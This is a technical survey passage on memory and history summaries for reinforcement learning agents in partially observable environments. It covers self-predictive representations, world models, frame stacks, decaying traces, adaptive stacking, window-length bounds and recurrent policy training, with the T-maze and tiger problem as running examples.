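The summary must give the expected reward and predict its own next value $z'$ as accurately as the full history does. An agent can then plan as well with the summary as with the full history.

Both conditions concern only the next step, but together they require the summary to keep facts that matter much later. At the T-maze's junction, the expected reward for turning north depends on the sign, so the summary there must differ between the two signs. One cell earlier, the history determines which junction summary comes next, so the summary in that cell must determine it too. The same argument applies to each cell back to the start.

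The summary can be much simpler than a belief. For a machine that wears out unseen between inspections, Subramanian and colleagues show that it is enough to know its condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. A belief would also work, but computing it requires the machine's transition probabilities, while these two facts can be tracked without them.

A learned summary meets the conditions only approximately. Suppose its reward prediction is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, and its predicted distribution over $z'$ is never further than $\delta$ from the true one. Let $V(h)$ be the best achievable return after history $h$, and $V^\pi(h)$ the return of the policy that is optimal according to the summary's own predictions. Then

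$$V(h) - V^{\pi}(h) \le \frac{2(\varepsilon + \gamma \rho \delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the error in the reward at one step.
- $\rho$ converts an error in the predicted distribution into an error in value. It is large when the learned values differ a lot between summaries, because mistaking one summary for another then matters more.
- $\gamma$ multiplies this second error because it concerns the next step.
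- Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up the errors of all later steps, with discounting.
- The 2 is there because the agent can overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so no return exceeds 10. If $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities, $\rho$ is at most 5, and errors of $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ give a loss of at most 1.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no return exceeds 100, but the bound for the same errors is 101, which is larger than any possible loss. The two errors are also worst cases over all histories, whereas training reduces an average over the histories in the data.

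The definition leads directly to a training loss, a weighted sum of the squared reward error and the squared distance between predicted and actual distributions. Subramanian and colleagues train a recurrent network to produce the summary by minimising this loss, while the policy that reads the summary learns at a slower rate. In their experiments the network predicts the next observation instead of the next summary, which is a stricter requirement. On the tiger problem and two other small tasks, their method came close to the best planner, but so did a recurrent policy trained with PPO from reward alone.

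### Three levels of summary

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, arrange such summaries in a hierarchy:

| Summary | What it must determine | May it drop the sign in the T-maze's corridor? | May it ignore a film on a television in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-sufficient | the best achievable return after each action | yes | yes |
| Self-predictive | the expected reward and its own next value | no | yes |
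| Observation-predictive | the expected reward and the next observation, with an update from the old summary | no | no |

Each level satisfies the requirements of the levels above it in the table, and the belief state belongs to the last. The entry for the sign is "yes" because the best return in the corridor is the same whichever way the sign pointed. A value-sufficient summary may therefore treat both cases alike there and separate them only at the junction, if it can be recomputed from the full history. A recurrent network can't return to the full history, so it has to remember the sign through the corridor. If it learns from returns alone, its only training signal for doing so comes from the junction.

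Ni and colleagues also prove that a summary which gives the correct best returns and predicts itself must predict the reward as well. The reward is what remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next summary from the value of the current one. An agent can therefore learn a self-predictive summary by adding one loss to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without a separate reward model:

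$$\big\| g(f(h), a) - f(h') \big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the encoder that turns a history into a summary, $g$ predicts the next summary, and $h'$ is the history one step later.

### Collapse and the stopped gradient

The encoder appears on both sides of this loss, so a useless encoder can minimise it. If $f$ gives the same output for every history, $g$ can predict that output perfectly and the loss is zero.

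A case with single numbers shows how training gets there. Let the history be a number $x$, the next history $x'$, and the summary $\phi x$, and let the predictor multiply the summary by $\theta$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta\phi x - \phi x')^2\big] = \phi^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\theta x - x')^2\big]$$

Halving $\phi$ cuts the loss to a quarter, so gradient descent keeps shrinking $\phi$ unless the prediction is already perfect.

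The remedy is to treat the target $\phi x'$ as a constant $\bar\phi x'$ when computing the gradient, which is called stopping the gradient. The gradients are then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\phi} = 2\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta\phi x - \bar\phi x')\,x\big], \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} = 2\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta\phi x - \bar\phi x')\,x\big]$$

The updates to $\theta$ and $\phi$ contain the same average. Once the predictor $\theta$ fits the data, that average is zero and $\phi$ stops changing. Ni and colleagues prove a general version for linear encoders that read a fixed number of recent steps. If the predictor is always fully fitted and training takes infinitely small steps, $\phi^\top\phi$ never changes. The components of the summary can still change what they measure, but they cannot shrink or merge into one.

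This prevents the summary from collapsing but does not make it useful. In the single-number case, the encoder learns nothing from this loss, and what the summary contains depends heavily on the accompanying reinforcement learning loss.

Real networks are not linear, so Ni and colleagues measured the rank of the summaries, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. On simulated robots with 50-number summaries, both rank and returns fell sharply without a stopped gradient. On 20 small grid worlds with a narrow field of view and a reward only for success, the summaries lost rank with a plain stopped gradient and kept it only when the target came from a slowly moving average of past encoders.

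The grid worlds also allowed a fair comparison of the three levels, because the same learning algorithm trained each one. Observation prediction did best, followed by self-prediction and then the value-only agent. These grid worlds are deterministic and their observations contain little irrelevant detail, which favours predicting observations. When Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 channels of random noise to the robots' inputs, observation prediction deteriorated much faster than self-prediction. The value-only agent did worse than both, even though its training did not require it to predict the noise. Ni and colleagues recommend self-prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction when rewards are rare.

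Another choice is whether the reward should shape the encoder. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), prediction alone trains the encoder, and the policy's gradient stops before reaching it. On the grid worlds, Ni and colleagues found that training all the parts together did at least as well as training them separately. The benefit of a prediction loss varies with the task. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, a 2025 paper on on-policy learning, reports that a self-prediction loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

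### World models as memory

A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action, so that a policy can practise on predicted experience. In the Dreamer family of agents it also serves as the memory. At each step the model computes

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(z \mid m_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z \mid m_t, o_t)$$

The vector $m_t$ is a recurrent memory. The sample $\hat z_t$ is a guess at the present situation made before the agent sees the observation, and $z_t$ is the guess revised afterwards. Like the belief update, this method predicts and then corrects, but it uses learned vectors instead of named states.

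The model is trained to use $m_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A further loss term penalises the distance between the guess and the revised version, which pushes $m_t$ to hold information that helps predict the next step. The policy then trains on imagined runs, typically 15 steps long, in which the model uses its own guesses instead of observations. According to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), DreamerV2 was the first agent trained in imagination to outperform humans at Atari games, and DreamerV3 was the first world model to work across many domains without tuning.

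*World Models* (2026), a survey, states that recurrent world models maintain coherent beliefs over thousands of steps in NetHack, a dungeon game with a partly visible map. Simple memory tests suggest that their memory covers far fewer steps. In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) used a task whose first observation determines the correct action at the end. DreamerV3 learned it only when the two were at most about 30 steps apart.

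Recall to Imagine keeps DreamerV3's prediction losses almost unchanged but replaces its recurrent network with state-space layers, which update their memory linearly. On a set of recall puzzles, it could use observations from roughly 100 steps back. In the Memory Maze, where an agent must repeatedly find its way to named objects in episodes of up to 4,000 steps, it matched Dreamer in the smallest of four mazes, beat it in the other three, and beat the human score in all but the largest. On Atari and robot control, which need little memory, it performed about as well as DreamerV3, and it trained up to nine times faster. Since both agents learned from nearly the same losses, the difference in memory must come largely from the state-space layers.

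Recall to Imagine carries one vector forward in time and passes another to its predictors. In memory tasks, policy learning worked when the policy's input was the vector carried forward, but could break down when it was the vector passed to the predictors.

Dreamer's reconstruction loss is a weak way to train memory, because the model has already seen the observation it must reconstruct and can do well by copying it. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) removes the image reconstruction. Its agent, NE-Dreamer, predicts an encoding of the next image from the history so far. To keep the encodings from collapsing to a constant, it uses a stopped gradient and a loss on correlations. Across a batch, each predicted number should correlate perfectly with its own target and not at all with the other targets, so a constant scores badly because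 it correlates with nothing.

Bredis and colleagues compared agents with 12 million parameters each on four 3D navigation tasks that require memory. After 50 million steps, with five seeds each, on all four tasks NE-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3 and two agents that do not reconstruct images. Almost the entire gain disappeared when they changed the target from the next image to the current one. The same happened when they removed the transformer that makes the prediction, a network that can look back over the whole sequence, so the new target is only part of the explanation. On standard robot control tasks, NE-Dreamer matched DreamerV3.

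### Summaries that answer questions

A designer can also specify what the summary must predict as a set of questions. Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptive History Representations*, call a summary descriptive if it yields the same answers as the full history to every question that matters for the task. PSRs are a special case in which the questions are tests. Belief states are another, in which each question asks for the probability of one hidden state.

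In the experiments, the summary is a text profile of at most 256 tokens (word pieces). A language model writes it after reading ten of a user's past interactions with a shop or film service. An answering agent answers questions from the profile alone, and a deciding agent uses the profile to recommend an item. All three roles use the same model with different prompts.

The questions come from hindsight. Once an interaction record is complete, a question generator can look at what the user did later and ask which of two films the user would prefer, with the later ratings as the answer key. For shopping data it also asks for a review in the user's style. Training maximises

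$$(1-\lambda)\,V(\pi) - \lambda\,D$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected recommendation reward, $D$ measures how far the agent's answers are from the true ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. $D$ is hard to compute directly, so a separate network learns to tell true answers from the agent's, and its output becomes a reward for the profile writer and the answering agent.

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answering agent picked the item the user preferred. Reward is the user's rating of the recommended item, scaled from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the model's results before and after 1,000 rounds of training.

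| Data | Model | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon clothing | Gemma V3 4B | 0.34 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.83 |
| Amazon clothing | Gemma V3 12B | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Amazon clothing | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| MovieLens films | Gemma V3 4B | 0.37 → 0.74 | 0.61 → 0.79 |
| MovieLens films | Gemma V3 12B | 0.58 → 0.84 | 0.64 → 0.93 |
| MovieLens films | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.68 → 0.92 |

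The largest gains should be discounted somewhat. The untrained 4B model's accuracy of 0.34 on a choice between two items is worse than chance, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format, so part of its gain may come from learning the format. The larger models gained modestly on clothing and substantially on films.

The comparison also sets trained models against untrained ones, so it doesn't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of training on the recommendation reward. The best evidence for the questions themselves is that the reward generally rose as Tennenholtz and colleagues asked more questions. Accuracy also depended heavily on the measure $D$. The 4B model reached 0.71 on clothing with total variation distance, but only 0.42 and 0.40 with two other standard measures.

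When human raters had to predict a clothing customer's choices from the 4B model's profiles, the trained version won 53% of comparisons, against 56% with the AI rater. For the reviews, the figures were 73% and 85%.

The histories were short, and on the film data the reward peaked at about five to ten interactions and declined with longer histories. Each test also consisted of a single recommendation, so no profile had to retain a fact over a long series of decisions.

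## Windows, frame stacks and running aggregates

Most of the summaries described so far need either a model of the environment or a network trained to make predictions. A designer can also write the update rule by hand. The simplest rules take one line of code and no training, and the policy uses the result in place of the state. In the table below, $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, written as $d$ numbers.

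| Memory | Update | Numbers stored | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame stack | add $x_t$, drop the oldest | $k \times d$ | everything older than $k$ steps |
| Maximum | $m_t = \max(m_{t-1}, x_t)$, entry by entry | $d$ | when and how often something happened, and whether it still holds |
| Count | $c_t = c_{t-1} + x_t$ | $d$ | the order of events |
| Decaying trace | $z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)x_t$ | $d$ | in practice, detail from long ago |

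### Frame stacks

*Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) describes stacking the last $k$ observations as the predominant approach to partial observability. Stacking works well when the missing information is recent. For example, a single frame from an Atari game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, while a stack of four frames shows both.

Frame stacking fails when the corridor is too long for the stack. If the junction of the T-maze is ten moves from the road sign, an agent with a stack of ten observations arrives with nine corridor observations and the junction itself in the stack, whichever sign it saw. The policy therefore receives the same input in both cases and turns the correct way half the time, as a memoryless policy would. A stack of eleven solves the maze only if the agent walks straight to the junction, because one wasted step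 pushes the sign out of the stack. An untrained agent wastes many steps.

If the stack also holds actions, the agent can use its own behaviour to remember the sign. Suppose the stack covers the last five actions and observations. The agent can bump into the corridor wall once every five steps if the goal is north, and walk without bumping if it is south. At the junction, a bump in the stack then means the goal is north. Two bumps, at −0.1 each, are enough to preserve this information down the ten-move corridor and earn the reward of 4. A learner is unlikely to find this strategy, since the first bump is useless until the rest of the strategy is in place.

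Longer stacks need more memory and computation. A table-based learner needs an entry for every possible stack, which means $4^{11}$, or about 4.2 million, entries for four possible observations and a stack of eleven steps. A neural network shares what it learns between similar stacks, but its input still grows with $k$, and the computation in a transformer grows with $k^2$.

### Maxima and counts

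The element-wise maximum records the highest value that each entry of the observation has reached so far. If the entries are yes-or-no facts, it records which have been true at least once. The corridor's length no longer matters, and the memory is no larger than one observation.

Whether a running maximum preserves the sign depends on how observations are encoded. Bakker's maze shows the signs as 011 and 110 and the corridor as 101. The elementwise maximum of either sign and the corridor is 111, so the sign is lost after one step. With a one-hot encoding, which gives each of the four possible observations its own entry, the sign's entry becomes 1 at the start and stays there.

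A running maximum is reliable only while the facts it records stay true. Suppose the agent plays several rounds of the T-maze in one episode, with a new random sign each time. Once it has seen both signs, both entries stay at 1 and it has to guess at every later junction. Its probability of success is 1 in the first round, 0.75 in the second and 0.625 in the third, and keeps falling towards 0.5. A defender that keeps a maximum over its alerts has the same problem after it cleans an infected machine, because the old alert stays in the maximum. A maximum is better suited to a simulated penetration test (a practice attack on a network), because a machine that the attacker has discovered usually stays discovered.

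The maximum also keeps false alarms. If a detector wrongly fires with probability 0.01 at each step, the maximum has a 63% chance of holding a false alarm after 100 steps. The designer can add a rule that resets an entry when an event makes it out of date, but must then know which events do so.

Counts cope better with noise. If the hidden state never changes and each observation depends only on that state, the probability of the whole sequence is a product,

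$$\Pr(o_1, \ldots, o_t \mid s) = \prod_o O(o \mid s)^{c(o)},$$

where $c(o)$ is the number of times the agent has seen $o$. The order drops out, so the counts and the starting belief determine the present belief exactly. The tiger problem is a case of this between one door and the next, which is why a counter is enough there.

When the hidden state can change, the order of observations matters and counts become misleading. An agent that has heard "left" fifty times must hear "right" more than fifty times before its counts favour the right, even if the tiger moved long ago. Counts also keep growing, so an episode ten times longer than those in training gives the policy network inputs far outside the range it was trained on.

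### Decaying traces

A decaying trace gives an observation from $n$ steps ago the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^n$, where the forgetting factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. In the one-hot T-maze with $\lambda = 0.9$, the entry for the sign is $0.1 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.035$ when the agent reaches the junction. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it is about 0.0005.

In principle, a trace can preserve the full history. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) proves that two different finite histories never have the same trace if $\lambda$ is rational and the observation vectors are linearly independent, as one-hot vectors are. If two histories did, $\lambda$ would solve a polynomial equation whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, which no rational number strictly between 0 and 1 can do. Different histories can share a trace when $\lambda$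 is irrational. For example, with $\lambda \approx 0.618$, which satisfies $\lambda + \lambda^2 = 1$, the sequences B, B, A and A, A, B (oldest first) leave the same trace because the newest observation weighs as much as the two before it together.

Older observations are harder to read out of the trace. Eberhard and colleagues show that two histories that agree on their last $m$ steps have traces at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda^m$ apart. A policy that must treat them differently therefore has to change its output sharply over a very small distance, and neural networks learn such steep functions less easily than gentle ones.

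How steep the function has to be depends on $\lambda$. For a sign that the agent saw $k-1$ steps ago, the weight is greatest at $\lambda = (k-1)/k$, where it is at least $1/(ek)$. This weight is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the corridor, so in a corridor ten times as long as the one above, the sign's entry is still about 0.004. In theory, this is enough to separate traces from windows. In the T-maze, with four possible observations, the logarithm of the number of value functions a learner has to choose among grows like $4^k$ for windows and at most like $k^3$ for traces. At $k = 11$ that is 4.2 million against 1,331, leaving out constants. The number of episodes the guarantee requires depends on the size of this set.

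Traces have an advantage over windows only when they forget slowly. Eberhard and colleagues find that the two are equivalent up to constant factors when $\lambda$ is below one half. A large $\lambda$ also helps when observations are noisy and the hidden state changes slowly, since the trace then averages recent readings.

The test used a random walk over 1,001 positions. The agent sees only which of 11 zones it is in, and half the time it sees a random zone instead. A linear value function on the trace has 11 parameters, whereas one on a full window of $m$ steps has $11^m$. The trace gave much better predictions of returns than the full window, and it also did better than a smaller window model with $11m$ parameters.

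In a T-maze they then trained PPO on two traces, one with $\lambda = 0$ (the current observation) and one with $\lambda = (k-1)/k$. Over 50 seeds this agent outperformed frame stacking in long corridors, even though the stack was exactly long enough to hold the sign. They set both $\lambda$ and the stack size $k$ from the known length of the corridor, which helped both agents. An error in $\lambda$ matters less than an error in $k$, because the sign fades gradually from a trace but drops out of a stack all at once.

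### Letting the agent choose what to keep

A stack that holds the sign and the current observation is enough for the T-maze, however long the corridor is, but an ordinary stack always drops its oldest entry. Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose adaptive stacking, in which the agent chooses at each step both its action in the environment and which observation to drop from the stack, possibly the newest. The same reward trains both choices.

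The idea of agents managing their own memory is old, but Bakker's table-based learner did badly at managing a single memory bit. Demir (2023) later let a table-based agent choose whether to push each observation onto its stack, though a full stack still lost its oldest entry. Keeping real observations is probably easier to learn than setting an arbitrary bit, because the agent doesn't have to invent a code and learn to read it at the same time.

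Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained PPO for a million steps on a T-maze of length 16 and tested it on one of length 1,000,000. With an adaptive stack of two observations, the agent chose correctly every time, whether its policy was a feed-forward network, a recurrent network or a transformer. With an ordinary stack of 16, all three architectures learned the training maze but failed the test. A plain stack of 16 could not have succeeded, because the sign leaves it after 16 steps. The notable result is that the learned rule for dropping observations still worked in a corridor more than 60,000 times longer than the one used in training.

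In FetchReach, a harder test, a simulated robot arm has to reach a target that changes every 50 steps and is visible only for the first two steps after each change. The agent cannot observe the arm's joint velocities. An adaptive stack of 4 observations did better than an ordinary stack of 50, which holds everything relevant. In a transformer, the shorter stack cuts the computation that grows with the square of stack length by a factor of about 150. After training with targets that lasted 50 steps, the agent with the adaptive stack could still reach a target it had seen a million steps earlier.

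On three other tasks (a maze in which the goal depends on two cues, a Rubik's cube with one face visible at a time, and a small memory room), adaptive stacking also beat ordinary stacks of the same size. However, someone still has to choose the stack size, which in these experiments was usually the known minimum. With the size fixed, agents in the T-maze made more memory errors as the corridor grew longer.

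The method's theoretical support is a little weaker than its experimental support. An agent that holds only the sign and one corridor observation does not know how far it has walked. In a corridor of three cells, the value it learns for that stack is an average of $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^3$. This is harmless, because walking east is best in all three cells. If the algorithm learns from complete returns, Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that it converges under the same conditions as with a long ordinary stack. Their proof for Q-learning also assumes that all histories leading to the same stack have the same value. Taken literally, that assumption fails in the three-cell corridor whenever $\gamma$ is below 1 and, by the paper's own account, in FetchReach, but the method worked on both.

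### When a short window provably suffices

For some POMDPs an ordinary window is good enough, and theorists can say how long it has to be, because the effect of the starting belief can fade as observations arrive. Suppose two agents in the tiger problem start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 that the tiger is on the left, and both then hear "left" three times. Their beliefs become 0.995 and 0.953, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04. An agent that reads only the last few steps is like one that started a few steps ago with the wrong belief. If the effect of a wrong starting belief fades quickly, the agent loses little by ignoring everything earlier. This fading is known as filter stability.

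What washes out the error can be the observations or the movement of the hidden state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, rely on observations alone. They call a POMDP observable if, for some $\omega > 0$ and any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\|O^\top b - O^\top b'\|_1 \ge \omega\,\|b - b'\|_1,$$

where $O^\top b$ is the distribution of the next observation that follows from $b$. In words, different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different predictions of what the agent will see. While the agent listens, the tiger problem meets this condition with $\omega = 0.7$. So does any sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, with $\omega = 0.5$. The T-maze fails because all its corridor cells look the same.

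The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the distance between a true belief and a wrong one. The prediction step of the belief update cannot increase this distance. The correction step reduces it, on average, by exactly the divergence between the two predicted distributions of observations, and observability guarantees that these differ as long as the beliefs do. This argument alone shows only that the distance shrinks polynomially, which would require windows longer than the whole episode. Golowich and colleagues prove that it shrinks exponentially by also tracking how much the distance varies from one observation to the next.

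A policy can therefore come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum by reading only about the last $\log(|S|H/\epsilon)/\omega^4$ steps, where $H$ is the length of the episode. Doubling $H$ adds only a constant number of steps to the window. Planning over all windows of that length takes quasipolynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. In the formal version of the theorem, the guaranteed shrinkage per step is a factor of $1 - \omega^4/2^{40}$, where $2^{40}$ is about a trillion. The theorem therefore shows how the window needs to grow, but $k$ has to be chosen by experiment.

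That planner takes $T$ and $O$ as inputs. Learning theorists used to assume an oracle, a black box that solves the planning problem and whose computation isn't counted. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same belief contraction to avoid needing one.

Other theorists have used different assumptions. Liu and colleagues (2022) study "weakly revealing" POMDPs, where different mixtures of hidden states must again produce distributions of observations that differ by some margin. They show that an agent can then learn from a manageable number of episodes, though their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation. In the "decodable" POMDPs of Efroni and colleagues (2022), the last $m$ steps determine the hidden state exactly, so a window of length $m$ can replace it. In their work on finite windows, Kara and Yüksel (2020, 2023)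 assume that the hidden state mixes, meaning that from any state, the environment is likely to move to one it could also have reached from elsewhere. The past then loses its importance even if the observations are poor.

The two running examples show how differently these conditions behave:

| Assumption | Tiger problem, while listening | T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| Observable or weakly revealing | holds | fails, as corridor cells look alike |
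| Decodable from $m$ steps | fails, as the agent is never certain | holds only if the agent never dawdles |
| Hidden state mixes | fails, as the tiger stays put | fails, as moves are deterministic |

Golowich and colleagues argue that assumptions about the observations are easier to satisfy, since an engineer can often add a better sensor but can seldom change the environment's dynamics. Mixing also has to hold for every action the agent might take. Their own condition is limited too, because it requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

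*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) gives a bound simple enough to evaluate numerically. The bound assumes that every action and observation shrinks the distance between any two beliefs by a factor of at least $1-\rho$. Mixing is the usual way to meet this strong requirement. The tiger problem does not meet it, even though its beliefs converge on average. For example, beliefs of 0.05 and 0.15 that the tiger is on the left become 0.23 and 0.50 after a report of "left", so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.27.

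Under the assumption, treat the last $l$ steps as a state and compute the best value in the resulting MDP. With rewards between 0 and 1, it differs from the best achievable value in the POMDP by at most

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)^l}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma(1-\rho)^l}{(1-\gamma)\big((1-\gamma)+\gamma(1-\rho)^l\big)}$$

When $\rho = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, no value exceeds 10. A 5-step window bounds the error at 5.0, which is almost useless, but the bound falls to 0.19 with 10 steps and 0.0002 with 20. If each step shrinks the gap by only a tenth ($\rho = 0.1$), the agent needs 66 steps to reach 0.19. Even a 10-step window needs a large table, since three actions and two observations make about 60 million windows.

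Their second result is about learning, and is closer to what practitioners do when they run an actor-critic method on a frame stack. The algorithm alternates between estimating a value function over windows and shifting the policy towards actions with high estimates. The estimation step treats the window as a Markov state, which it is not. Earlier proofs avoided this problem by using a more demanding estimation method, or covered only Q-learning in the limit of endless data. Anjarlekar and colleagues show that the standard method works with a finite amount of data, up to two errors. One shrinks exponentially with the length of the window, and the other depends on how well a linear function of the chosen features can represent the values.

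### A lower bound that has lost its support

Golowich and colleagues also gave a lower bound that rules out any algorithm substantially faster than their quasipolynomial planner, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis is the conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time $2^{o(n)}$, meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses.

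The argument turns a formula into an observable POMDP made of many trials. In each trial the environment picks a hidden clause, and the agent's actions assign values to all the variables, a block at a time. The trial fails if the assignment violates the clause. Each observation reveals the state with probability $\omega$ and is random otherwise, so in a few trials the agent learns nothing about the clause and has to choose an assignment without that information. With enough trials, an agent can expect to pass them all only if one assignment satisfies every clause. The POMDP has roughly $e^{2\sqrt{\omega n}}$ states, so a sufficiently fast planner would solve 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ steps.

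The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to polynomial factors, as Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. The lower bound for observable POMDPs relied on the hypothesis, so it is no longer established, though nobody has shown it to be wrong. The same is true of a companion result that planning takes exponential time if only pairs of individual states, rather than all pairs of beliefs, have to produce different observations.

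The planner, the theorem about shrinking beliefs and the proof that planning in general POMDPs is PSPACE-complete do not use the hypothesis.

Much of the lower bound could be rebuilt on a weaker conjecture, that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$. Because the POMDP is so much smaller than $2^n$, a polynomial-time planner for a fixed $\omega$ would solve 3-SAT within that time, so the conjecture rules out such a planner. The new algorithms are far too slow to refute the conjecture, since their exponent is only slightly smaller than $n$. If their running time turned out to be close to the best possible, the same construction would also show that the quasipolynomial planner is nearly optimal.

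Today's planners will not get any faster as a result. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

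## Recurrent policies and how they are trained

The designer of a frame stack or a decaying trace fixes the update rule before training starts. A recurrent policy learns its update rule from reward, along with everything else. It has a hidden vector $m_t$, typically a few hundred numbers, and at each step a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes the new vector from the old one and the latest input:

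$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The input $x_t$ contains an encoding of the current observation, and often the last action and reward. One output layer turns $m_t$ into action probabilities, and another turns it into a value estimate. The vector $m_t$ usually starts each episode as all zeros. While acting, the agent stores only $m_t$, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

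### Gates

The simplest version is $m_t = \tanh(W m_{t-1} + U x_t)$, where $W$ and $U$ are learned matrices. Every step multiplies the whole memory by $W$ and squashes the result, so in the T-maze the memory of the road sign has to last through ten of these updates.

Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997 and Bakker used in the T-maze, adds a second vector $c_t$, the cell. Gates control what enters and leaves it. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from $m_{t-1}$ and $x_t$:

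$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad m_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and $\tilde c_t$ is the candidate new content. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes to the rest of the network.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, manages with one vector:

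$$m_t = (1 - z_t) \odot m_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde m_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the update gate. A second gate controls how much of the old vector goes into the candidate $\tilde m_t$.

The GRU formula is a decaying trace with $1 - z_t$ in place of the forgetting factor $\lambda$, but the network computes this factor anew at every step and for every entry. It can open the gate when a road sign appears and keep it almost shut in the corridor. If the T-maze has several rounds, it can overwrite the old sign with the new one, which a running maximum cannot do. But a gate is never completely shut. An entry that keeps 99% of its value per step retains 90% after ten steps, 37% after a hundred and almost nothing after a thousand.

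### Backpropagation through time

To train the network, the learner treats each step of an episode as one layer of a very deep network whose layers all share the same parameters, and computes gradients backwards through it. The gradient of the loss $L_t$ at step $t$ is a sum over all the earlier steps at which the parameters affected the memory:

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k \le t} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial m_t} \left( \prod_{j=k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial m_j}{\partial m_{j-1}} \right) \frac{\partial m_k}{\partial \theta}$$

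The last factor includes only the direct effect of the parameters at step $k$. In the T-maze, the network learns to store the sign through the term for the first step, which contains a product of ten derivatives.

If the memory is a single number and each derivative in the product is 0.9, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003. The gradient has vanished, and the network learns almost nothing from that far back. If each derivative is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and one update can ruin the policy. Clipping the gradient to a maximum size limits the damage from exploding gradients but doesn't stop gradients from vanishing. Gates help with that because the derivative along an LSTM's cell is roughly the forget gate, which the network can hold close to 1.

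Backpropagation through a whole episode requires storing every intermediate result. Truncated backpropagation through time cuts the episode into segments, passes the hidden vector from one segment to the next, and stops the gradient at each cut. The agent can then remember things for longer than a segment but has no direct way of learning to do so. With segments of five steps and a corridor of ten moves, the agent sees the sign in the first segment and reaches the junction in the third, so the gradient from the turn never reaches the step at which it saw the sign. If the network happens to carry a trace of the sign, training on the last segment can teach it to use that trace, but nothing strengthens the trace.

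### What replay does to hidden states

Off-policy algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly. A memoryless agent can learn from any single stored step, but a recurrent agent has to replay a sequence and needs an initial hidden vector. Starting every sequence from zeros is easy, but the network then trains with an empty memory in the middle of episodes, where its memory would never be empty when acting. Replaying whole episodes avoids this problem but requires a lot of computation.

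Kapturowski et al. (2019), in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied two remedies in R2D2, a recurrent Q-learning agent. One is to store the agent's hidden vector at the time and start the replay from it. But an older version of the network produced that vector. If training has since changed how the network encodes the road sign, the stored vector is stale, and the current network will misinterpret it.

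The other remedy is burn-in, in which the learner replays the steps before the ones it trains on to produce a starting vector. Given a stored sequence of 120 steps, it might run the current network over the first 40 without computing a loss and then train on the other 80. This works when the effect of the vector at the start of the burn-in fades, much as a wrong starting belief fades in the tiger problem. Burn-in can't recover a road sign that the agent saw before those 40 steps, for which the stored vector is the only source. The two remedies work best together because the stored vector supplies the old information and the burn-in lets the current network correct that vector before training.

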